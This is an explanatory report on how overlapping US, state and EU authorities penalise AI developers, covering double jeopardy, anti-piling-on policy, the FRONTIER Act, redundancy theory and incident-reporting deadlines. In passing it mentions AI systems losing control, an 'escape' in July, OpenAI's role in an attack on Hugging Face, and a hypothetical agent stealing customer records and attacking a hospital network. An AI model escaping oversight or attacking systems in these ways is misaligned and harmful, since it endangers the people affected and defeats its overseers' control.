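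The Supreme Court upheld the second prosecution by seven votes to two in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Justice Alito reasoned that an offence is the breaking of a law and that each sovereign makes its own laws, so two sovereigns mean "two laws, and two 'offences.'" Thirty-six states, led by Texas, had asked the Court to keep this dual-sovereignty doctrine. They included California, Iowa and Arizona, which have all since sued OpenAI.

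Two states are also separate sovereigns. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), a man who had hired killers to murder his wife pleaded guilty in Georgia to avoid a death sentence, and Alabama then tried him for the same killing and sentenced him to death. Federal agencies all belong to the same sovereign. If the Justice Department convicted a company of a federal crime, it could not prosecute the company again for that offence, but the FTC could still seek civil penalties.

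Governments repeat each other's prosecutions less often than the Constitution allows. Under the Justice Department's *Petite* policy, federal prosecutors normally do not follow a state prosecution with one of their own unless the state case left a substantial federal interest unprotected. California's Penal Code treats a federal conviction or acquittal for the same act as a defence to a state prosecution. But both rules apply only to criminal cases, so neither would help OpenAI against civil suits by ten states.

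The European test gives companies more protection at almost every step. In Europe a severe administrative fine can count as criminal whatever national law calls it, whereas an American court starts from the legislature's choice. European courts compare the facts of the two cases, while American courts compare the elements of the offences. A final decision in one EU country can block a case in another, but this protection does not exist between American states. European authorities must also coordinate and keep the total proportionate if they want to impose two penalties for the same facts. The American rule has the advantage of being clear at the start. The justices complained that under the *Halper* test a defendant might have to go through a whole second trial to learn whether it was allowed, and Advocate General Bobek made much the same objection to the European approach.

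### The Justice Department's policy on "piling on"

In May 2018 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced a policy against "piling on", a football term for jumping on a player who is already down. NYU's *DOJ Calls Foul On Duplicative Corporate Penalties* noted that many companies weigh the risk of piling on when deciding whether to report their own misconduct. This matters for AI because often only the developer knows that a test went wrong.

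The Department of Justice's policy on duplicate penalties is section 1-12.100 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers. According to *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, different parts of the department should coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplicate penalties for the same misconduct. They should also "endeavor, as appropriate" to consider what the company is paying to other federal, state, local or foreign authorities. Prosecutors can decide not to reduce a penalty if, for example, the misconduct was especially bad or the company was slow to disclose it.

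The policy was still in the manual in April 2026, but the department had changed how its prosecutors credit other payments. Galeotti (2025), in *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties*, told the Criminal Division, which he then headed, to put victims first. He wrote that prosecutors should generally not credit a penalty paid into a state's general treasury against a criminal fine that would go to the Crime Victims Fund.

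Suppose a company has agreed to pay a state $30 million, and prosecutors think an $80 million criminal fine is right for the same conduct (the figures are invented). If the state puts the money into its general treasury, prosecutors should normally ask for the full $80 million, and the company pays $110 million in total. If the state uses the money to support victims, prosecutors can credit it against the fine, and the total can stay at $80 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Reaffirms Anti-Piling On Policy* (2025) described the memo as largely in line with the 2018 policy, but it looks like a real narrowing of that policy for companies that also face state penalties.

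Galeotti's rule for payments to foreign authorities is more flexible. Prosecutors weigh factors such as where the harm occurred, how far the cases overlap and which authority found the main evidence. The company has to ask for a coordinated settlement early, and normally has to pay the other authority within a year of settling with the Criminal Division. An AI company that settled with the division in 2027 could therefore expect little credit for a fine from the EU's AI Office in 2029.

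In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all corporate criminal investigations except antitrust. According to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026), it replaced separate policies on companies that report their own misconduct. Section 1-12.100 is a separate provision and remained in effect.

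Companies cannot enforce the piling-on policy in court. It binds only the Justice Department, so the authorities acting on the 2026 incidents have no duty to follow it.

### Settlements and the Excessive Fines Clause

Authorities can also avoid duplicate penalties by settling together. In 2018, Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, agreed to pay $853 million to settle a corruption case. The Justice Department and the US securities regulator took 10% each and left 80% to Brazil. American bank regulators often divide penalties in a similar way.

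State attorneys general can do the same, and Zweifel-Keegan points to a large multistate settlement with Meta over minors' use of social media. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separately. They can still settle jointly, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to want that, but no law requires a state to reduce its claim because another state has been paid.

The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines covers civil penalties that are at least partly meant to punish. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller whose only crime was failing to declare the cash, because the forfeiture was "grossly disproportional" to the offence. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that the ban also binds the states.

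The Excessive Fines Clause is poorly suited to limiting stacked penalties. Courts compare a fine with the offence it punishes, so two governments may each impose a proportionate fine without either having to justify the total. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a hotel company that went without workers' compensation insurance for years, but it told the lower tribunals to assess each daily fine, not their sum. Under laws that count every day as a new violation, that approach would leave the total largely unchecked.

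### Which laws apply to AI developers in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so the federal role falls mostly to the FTC. States rely on consumer protection law and, in a few cases, on new statutes for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

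| Law | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, ban on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Usually none for a first breach; $53,088 per violation of an FTC order or rule (2025 figure) |
| State consumer protection law | State attorney general | Per violation: $2,500 in California, $10,000 in Arizona, $40,000 in Iowa |
| SB 53 | California attorney general only | $1 million per violation |
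| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of these laws requires an enforcer to deduct a penalty that another government has imposed. California's unfair competition law expressly makes its penalties cumulative with those under the state's other laws. The FTC Act generally leaves state consumer law in place.

California's SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state one only for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's requirements. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state's. If it then violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, so it avoids filing a duplicate report but could still be penalized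 twice. New York lawmakers borrowed heavily from SB 53 when they amended the RAISE Act, which appears to take a similar approach.

Overlap between the two state laws would be more inconvenient than ruinous. From January, a developer with a reportable incident may have to notify New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If it notified neither, the maximum penalties for a first violation of each law would total $2 million, far less than a large company could be fined under the EU's AI Act.

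Ordinary consumer law can produce far larger sums because each violation can carry its own penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Treating the whole marketing campaign as one violation would have produced a tiny fraction of that sum. Iowa allows a higher penalty per violation, but repeating the same conduct to more than one person does not by itself create separate violations there. How each state counts violations may therefore affect OpenAI's total penalties more than how many states sue.

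### The fight over preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Doing so would remove duplicate state penalties more completely than any of the limits above. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 and failed both times. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, lawmakers were circulating similar language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

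President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override them.

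A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order could work only through courts, agencies or Congress. SB 53 stayed in force, and California sued OpenAI eleven months after the order. The order's clearest effect was on Congress, where the administration pressed for a single national law.

The June 2026 executive order on AI security added another federal body and left the state ones in place. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the result licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that June. The framework does not shield a developer from state law, even if the government has tested the model.

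Meanwhile members of Congress wrote competing bills. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft could have displaced the frontier laws of three states (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), including Illinois, whose legislature had just passed its own bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Its federal transparency and auditing duties and its freeze on state powers would end after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

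A narrower House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's role in the attack on Hugging Face became public. It deals more directly with duplicate enforcement than any American AI law now in force. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, who would have to hire licensed outside assessors. Breaching those duties would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million.

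The bill would share enforcement between the federal government and the states:

- State attorneys general could opt in and sue for the same federal penalty, normally after notifying the US Attorney General.
- Once the US Attorney General sues, no state could start a case against the same company over the same violations while the federal one is pending.
- If a state has already sued, the court must pause its case. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

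These rules would prevent most parallel cases between the federal government and a state, but they don't cover two states suing over the same violation when the US Attorney General stays out. A company could argue that the $1 million ceiling limits the total penalty for the violation, regardless of who collects it. That argument would be stronger than under existing law, because both states would be enforcing the same federal statute and could not claim separate offences against separate sovereigns.

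The bill would also limit overlap among federal bodies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official, including the president, could use other powers to restrict a model on that ground. If this had been law in June, it might have ruled out using export controls against Anthropic, depending on the government's reasons.

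The bill would override state laws on outside auditing, incident reporting, and what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks. That covers the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules protecting minors, and their rules on their own use of AI. California's claims of unfair competition and public nuisance would therefore probably survive, except where they rest on a breach of SB 53. The effect on court orders is harder to predict. The bill protects general laws and orders that "do not target" AI developers, but an injunction requiring OpenAI to hire an outside auditor arguably does target one.

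The FRONTIER Act would also cover more incidents than SB 53. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, so an escape like the one in July could be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a different approach in the Senate, a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

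### One federal enforcer or many

Supporters of a national law mainly argue that it would make the rules clearer. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Their case is strongest for internal model testing, which a company cannot easily run differently for each state. A national regulator could also hire specialists that few states could afford.

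The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 wanted to keep the power to respond to AI risks in their own states. They can point out that the states acted while Congress was still debating. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so without state consumer law a developer that misled the public about its safeguards might pay no penalty. The reasoning in *Gamble* also supports them, since a state has its own interest in protecting its residents, whatever the federal government does.

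The patchwork of state AI laws may be less of a burden than its critics suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed and that those that became law were modest and close to what companies already did. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and sees their laws as possible models for a federal one. If the state laws are that mild, replacing them would save developers little, and the public would lose little too, provided the federal duties were at least as strong.

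The choice of rules is separate from the choice of enforcers, though people on both sides often treat them as one question. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set a single standard for catastrophic risks and still let willing states enforce it. That would answer the complaint about conflicting rules and leave some protection if the federal government failed to act. It would do less for a state that wanted stricter rules, because its attorney general could enforce only the federal ones.

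## Do several enforcers make companies comply better than one?

The FRONTIER Act would let willing states enforce a federal standard, which makes most sense if companies comply better when more than one authority can punish them. Scholars have debated since the 1960s whether they do, mostly using models and seldom data. Much of the disagreement is about whether the first authority keeps enforcing as before when a second is added, or leaves some of the work to it.

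### Redundancy as insurance

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication against reformers who wanted to merge offices that did the same job. He replied that engineers add spare parts on purpose. If a car's braking circuit fails one time in ten, a second independent circuit reduces the chance of having no brakes to one in a hundred, and a third to one in a thousand. He thought federalism and the separation of powers gave American government a similar margin of safety.

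The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Two regulators that share a budget or answer to the same minister may well fail together. AI enforcers also usually learn of a failed test from the developer or its victim, so if neither reports it, five authorities will probably miss it just as one would. Overlap is therefore likely to help more with known incidents, where one authority may act if another won't, than with finding unknown ones.

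Extra enforcers also make it more likely that a compliant company is wrongly penalised. Larry Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, showed that a structure that guards against one type of error tends to make the other more likely. If several NASA units must all approve a launch, they will stop more unsafe launches but also hold back more safe ones. Similarly, if each of two authorities independently has a 5% chance of wrongly penalising a compliant company, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%.

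### When each authority counts on the other

An agency might work less hard when another agency has the same task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that have their own aims and choose how hard to work, while a politician decides how many of them to give a task. In the model, a second agency helps the politician when the agencies' aims differ from hers. It helps less when one agency already shares her aims, because each agency then wants the job done but would rather the other did it. Two agencies can then achieve less than one would alone.

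Regulators with overlapping powers over AI safety could realistically each leave a case to the other. Few officials can examine a frontier model, and one with time for two cases has good reason to drop a third that the AI Office seems to be handling. That is a sensible use of time if the AI Office is handling it, but if the AI Office assumes the official's agency has the case, nobody pursues it.

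William Buzbee, an American law professor, described a related problem in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). Herders overuse a common pasture because nobody owns it. Buzbee argued that regulators do too little about a social problem when many of them could tackle it but none owns it. Voters don't know whom to blame, and campaigners don't know whom to lobby. An official who does act takes on the burden and has to share the credit. Urban sprawl is one of his examples, since local, state and federal bodies all influence it and none is clearly responsible.

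The Grok images case fits this account, because several authorities could have acted on the risk before the images spread. It also fits the simpler explanation that regulators are slow and had not thought of the risk. The two explanations call for different remedies. If agencies rely on each other to act, lawmakers could make one of them responsible and judge it by its results. If no agency has taken up a problem, even a duty to answer complaints, such as the AI Office's duty to reply to national authorities within four months, may help.

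### Harder to capture

Some economists support separate regulators because separation makes collusion with companies easier to deter, regardless of how hard the regulators work. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who might hide what they know about a company in return for favours. A single regulator who knows everything about the company can demand large favours for staying silent. If two regulators each know only part, neither can promise silence on the whole matter, and each has to bargain without knowing what the other has found. The possible favours become smaller, and the government can deter collusion more cheaply.

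Bribery is probably not the main danger in AI regulation. A company can also win over a regulator by offering its staff future jobs, supplying most of its technical knowledge, or lobbying the politicians who set its budget. Having separate regulators helps against these too, as long as they don't all recruit from the same few companies or answer to the same politicians. An FTC official, an Iowa attorney general and the AI Office answer to very different people, so capturing all three would be difficult. The 27 national authorities under the AI Act are separate as well, but for most large chatbots the 2026 amendments replaced them with the AI Office alone. That change reduced duplicate fines but also removed some of this protection.

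### Overlap as a choice

Jacob Gersen (2006), in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, pointed out that legislators can give a task to one agency or several, and can cover a field completely or leave part of it to no agency. He argued that Congress can use overlap to make agencies compete, since an agency that might lose influence to a rival has a reason to build up expertise. Underlap, his word for the part left out, is one source of AI lawyers' current concerns about the AI Act's exemption for research and testing.

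Overlap can also be an accident of how legislatures work. In the US Congress, different committees oversee different agencies, and each committee has some reason to give its own agency a role.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treated overlap as a lasting feature of American government and examined how to manage it. They were sceptical of merging agencies, which is politically hard and can destroy the expertise that made each one useful. They preferred duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, and joint rules. One of their main examples is the joint standards for new cars issued in 2010 by the Environmental Protection Agency, which was responsible for greenhouse gases, and the highway safety regulator, which was responsible for fuel economy. Because burning less fuel serves both aims, carmakers got one coordinated set of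 targets.

This approach fits AI best where the agencies have similar aims. A joint rule is harder to write where their aims conflict, as when one agency orders a company to keep data and another orders it to erase the same data.

### Working out the odds

How much a second authority adds depends on how the authorities react to each other. Suppose each of two authorities acts on a given breach with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the chance that neither acts is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that at least one acts is 0.36, almost double the chance with one authority.

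Now suppose each authority halves its effort because the other exists, and so acts with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, slightly below the 0.2 of a single authority, and the public pays for two offices. Each authority can cut its effort by about 47%, to a probability of roughly 0.106, before the pair becomes less likely to act than a single authority.

The expected penalty also depends on what happens when both authorities act. If each imposes a full fine, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of one fine. If the law bars the second fine, or the second authority fully credits the first, the company pays at most one fine and the expected penalty is 0.36. A ban on double punishment therefore reduces the expected penalty by only a tenth, because both authorities act in 4% of cases if they act independently.

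Independence is a strong assumption, and the last two rows of the table do not assume it. The table shows what would happen to 100 breaches, with fines counted in units of one full fine.

| Arrangement | Breaches on which anyone acts | Breaches on which both act | Total fines if stacked | Total fines if the second is barred or credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Two, independent | 36 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
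| Two, independent, each at half effort | 19 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Two that always pick the same cases | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Two that divide the cases between them | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The total a company can expect to pay in fines depends on how often each authority acts and, if the law bars a second fine or credits the first against it, on how often the authorities choose the same cases. Two authorities that always pursue the same cases and credit each other's fines deter no more than one would. If they divide the cases between them, they reach twice as many breaches, and no company pays twice for the same one.

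Suppose a company can save €10 million by leaving out a safeguard, and each authority has a 20% chance of acting and imposing a €30 million fine. With one authority, the expected fine is €6 million, so leaving out the safeguard is profitable. With two authorities acting independently, the expected fine is €12 million if both can impose the full amount, or €10.8 million if each deducts any fine the other has imposed. Both figures exceed the €10 million saving. If the two authorities always pick the same cases and deduct each other's fines, the expected fine falls back to €6 million.

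Besides expected fines, real companies care about court orders, bad publicity and the safety of their own systems, and they can seldom estimate the probability that a regulator will act. Heavier expected penalties may also lead a company to avoid useful but risky work, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities. Still, the comparison suggests that critics of double punishment and supporters of strong enforcement have less reason to disagree than they think, provided that the authorities don't all pursue the same cases.

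### Following the strictest rule

Companies under several enforcers often adopt the strictest rule everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford explained why many firms follow EU standards worldwide even where the law doesn't require it. One of her conditions is that the product or process is hard to divide, so running separate versions costs more than following the strict rule everywhere. Training and testing a model meet this condition, but age checks don't, because a company can vary them by state.

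When a company must carry out an activity the same way for every authority, the strictest credible authority sets the standard, and authorities with weaker rules add little except paperwork. Adding enforcers then makes companies safer only if a new one is stricter, or more likely to act, than the existing ones.

When a company must satisfy several regulators, their combined requirements may go further than any one of them would have wanted. If one regulator insists on long tests before release and another on a large team of human reviewers, the company has to do both, though each regulator might have accepted its own safeguard as sufficient. Sometimes the requirements conflict, so the company can't comply by following the strictest one. Suppose one authority orders a developer to patch a flaw within three days and another forbids any change to the model until outsiders have tested it. The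 company will probably obey whichever order carries the larger penalty, even if the other matters more for safety.

### Reporting to authorities that may punish

Regulators depend on companies to report their own accidents, and overlap can discourage this. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can get offenders to come forward by setting their penalty slightly below what they would expect if they kept quiet. When several authorities can penalize the same accident, each can reduce its own penalty but can't promise that the others will do the same.

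With the figures above, a company that stays silent about a breach expects a fine of €6 million from a single authority (20% of €30 million). If the authority offers a reduced fine of €5 million for a confession, the company should confess. A second authority can reverse this if it has the same chance of finding out on its own, offers no discount, and learns of the breach from the confession. If it fines half of the companies it hears about, the expected cost of confessing is €20 million (€5 million plus half of €30 million), compared with €12 million for silence, so the company keeps quiet.

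Crediting does not solve the problem. If the second authority deducted the €5 million, confessing would still cost €17.5 million on average, against €10.8 million for silence. The second authority also has to honour the first one's leniency. A 2019 directive moved European cartel law in this direction by requiring national authorities to accept short-form applications from companies that have asked the Commission for leniency, which lets a company keep its place in the queue with each authority.

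A legal duty to report weakens a company's incentive to stay silent, because concealing an incident becomes a further breach. The chance that the victim will report the incident anyway, as Hugging Face could, also weakens it. The incentive is therefore probably strongest for accidents that remain inside the company or have no obvious victim.

Some laws protect companies that report incidents. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, reporting an incident must not by itself increase a company's liability. German data protection law goes further by requiring a company's consent before authorities can use its breach notice in proceedings to fine it. NIS2 also has an unusually clear rule against double fines. Once a data protection authority has fined a company under the GDPR, the cybersecurity authority may not fine it for the same conduct, though it can still order the company to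 fix the problem. The rule does not stop a data protection authority from fining a company that the cybersecurity authority has already fined.

### One incident, several deadlines

A single AI accident could set off several reporting duties, each with its own trigger, deadline and recipient.

| Law | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as death or serious harm to health | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
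| AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | A significant cybersecurity incident | National cyber response team or cybersecurity authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
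| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The duty for high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that define such systems begin to apply. NIS2 covers cloud providers and some other digital businesses. It does not list AI developers as such, but a developer that also sells cloud services may come under it.

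Suppose such a developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has copied customers' records from the developer's servers and then attacked a hospital's network. If all of these laws apply, the developer must warn the cyber response team by Tuesday. By Thursday it must send that team a fuller notice and separately notify the data protection authority. Its first report to the AI Office is due by Saturday. It must also report to California by 16 March, but only if the incident meets SB 53's narrower definition, for instance because a patient was hurt. The final NIS2 report is due in early April.

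Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes the required information as "similar but not identical", so the company can't send everyone the same form. Its engineers would also be writing reports on the days when they should be containing the agent. A sensible company would build its procedures around the shortest deadline and the longest questionnaire, which again means following the strictest rule.

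The duties can fall on different companies. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the stolen data must notify the data protection authority. If a lab's agents break into someone else's database, the victim reports the data breach and the lab reports the incident under AI law. Parallel duties are useful here because regulators can check one account against the other, and a lab that plays down its part risks being contradicted within days.

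Overlapping duties can still leave near misses uncovered. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and SB 53 does the same for a loss of control. The more than 80 losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI might therefore have required few or no reports. The AI Act does reduce duplication for providers of certain high-risk systems that already have to report incidents under equivalent EU rules. Under the AI Act, they need only report breaches of fundamental rights.

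### The proposed EU portal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing parallel reporting with a single portal. The proposal was part of a Digital Omnibus on data, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run the portal and pass each notification to the right authorities, an approach that Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* summarises as "report once, share many". The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk.

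The portal would mainly change where companies send their reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2's reporting triggers, content and deadlines would stay the same. Taylor Wessing's list of the laws that would use the portal includes NIS2, the GDPR and the EU's rules on financial firms' digital resilience, but not the AI Act. The developer in the example could have combined its reports on the stolen records and the cyberattack, but would still have had to report to the AI Office separately.

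According to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, several national governments disliked the plan because they thought an EU-level access point would be complex and could put the security of information systems, and national security, at risk. A database of every serious weakness in European companies would attract attackers. In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated their own *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026).

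On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed to replace the single portal with one entry point in each member state, plus an information point at EU level. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the text also has provisions on cross-border notification, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes these provisions as steps towards a harmonised framework. None of this is law yet, because the Council and the European Parliament can negotiate only after Parliament settles its position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects in February 2027.

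A shared entry point would save companies time, but it might also make them even more reluctant to report. If one form reaches every authority at once, a company can no longer tell a sympathetic regulator first. Lawmakers could offset this by extending the protections in NIS2 and German law to everything submitted through the new entry points.

### What fragmentation costs

The best evidence on cost comes from American companies in general. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) measures how far several federal agencies oversee the same issue. It takes every proposed rule, final rule and notice published from 1994 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the government's daily publication, and sorts the text into 100 topics using a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together.

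Next, they estimated how exposed each company was to each topic from the annual reports it files with the securities regulator. A company scores high on fragmentation if many agencies write about the topics that matter to it, and low if a single agency dominates them. The public dataset lists the quantity of regulation and the spread of a company's own topics separately, which matters because a large company with many businesses will meet more agencies and more rules whether or not the agencies overlap.

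Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that regulatory fragmentation raises companies' costs and lowers their productivity, profitability and growth. It also deters new companies from entering an industry and makes small companies more likely to leave. Duplicate requirements from different agencies explain some of these effects, but inconsistency between agencies explains more.

That last result is the most useful for AI policy. If inconsistency causes most of the cost, lawmakers could remove much of it by aligning definitions, forms and deadlines while keeping several enforcers. The effect on small companies suggests that overlapping duties could protect the largest AI developers from competition, because those developers can afford a compliance team for every regulator. Applying duties only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would with its heaviest duties, reduces that risk.

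Research in settings further from AI also supports the finding that duplication raises costs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundant authorities raised contractors' compliance costs, though not linearly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a more mixed effect, in which fragmentation stopped marginal takeovers but also worked as a screen. A similar screen might be welcome if it discouraged the most careless AI projects, but it could as easily discourage projects run by people with little money.

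The American fragmentation study does not show whether overlap makes companies safer, because it measures costs, growth and market entry rather than accidents or breaches. Higher costs could come from wasted paperwork or from precautions that companies would otherwise have skipped. The study also measures what federal agencies write, not how often they punish anyone, and it leaves out state attorneys general and foreign regulators, who account for much of the overlap in AI. American banks provide more direct evidence on behaviour because state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting the same ones.

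### Joint advice in the United Kingdom

Britain has tried to reduce the burden of overlap without changing any regulator's powers. In July 2020 its competition authority, its data protection regulator (the ICO) and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021. The forum is voluntary. It cannot fine a company or overrule a member, and each regulator still decides its own cases.

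Much of its work is agreeing on how its members' rules apply together. The competition authority and the ICO published a joint statement in 2021 on how competition and data protection law interact, and the ICO and Ofcom published another in 2022 on online safety and privacy. In 2023 the competition authority and the ICO jointly warned companies about website designs that push people into giving up personal data, which can break both data protection and consumer law.

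Cooperation also helped when Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The change looked good for privacy but could have strengthened Google's position in online advertising. The competition authority consulted the ICO and in 2022 accepted a single set of binding commitments from Google. If the two regulators had acted separately, one might have pressed Google to drop the cookies and the other to keep them.

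In April 2024 the forum opened its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot with about £2 million of government money. A company with a new AI or digital product could submit a question that concerned at least two of the regulators and receive one joint answer. The advice was free and informal and did not bind the regulators, so a company that followed it might still face a fine, though a regulator would find it awkward to punish conduct it had just helped to approve.

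In *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable* (2021), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the forum but thought voluntary cooperation was not enough, and called for stronger legal duties on regulators to work together. Its concern is understandable, because a voluntary forum works only as long as its members want it to.

The effect on compliance is harder to evaluate. Companies that ask for joint advice are already trying to obey the law, so comparing them with companies that didn't ask would make the scheme look more effective than it is. A fairer test would be to give places to applicants at random and compare how many in each group later broke a rule, but with a few dozen applicants the result would probably be too uncertain to use. The forum's approach also suits products that a company plans in advance better than accidents like the one in July, when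 nobody had thought to ask for advice beforehand.

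## What has fragmented bank supervision in the United States shown?

An American bank's charter, the licence that lets it operate, determines who supervises it. A bank with a national charter answers to the OCC, the Treasury agency that penalised John Hudson. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to one federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011 another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised thrifts, savings banks that mostly make home loans.

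The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge banks for examinations, but the OCC and most state departments charge fees to the banks they supervise and can lose substantial revenue when a large bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget, according to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005). When the bank's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

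All these supervisors use the same rating scale, called CAMELS after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). A bank that scores 3 or worse is examined more frequently, often pays higher fees, and may be ordered to change its practices. Because different authorities score the same banks on one scale, researchers can measure how differently they treat each one.

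### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Comparing federal and state ratings directly would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may pick the more lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law that let state and federal examiners take turns examining healthy state banks, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare these banks two sets of examiners in the same year. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule regardless of a bank's condition, any consistent difference in how the two sets of examiners rate the same bank must come mainly from the examiners.

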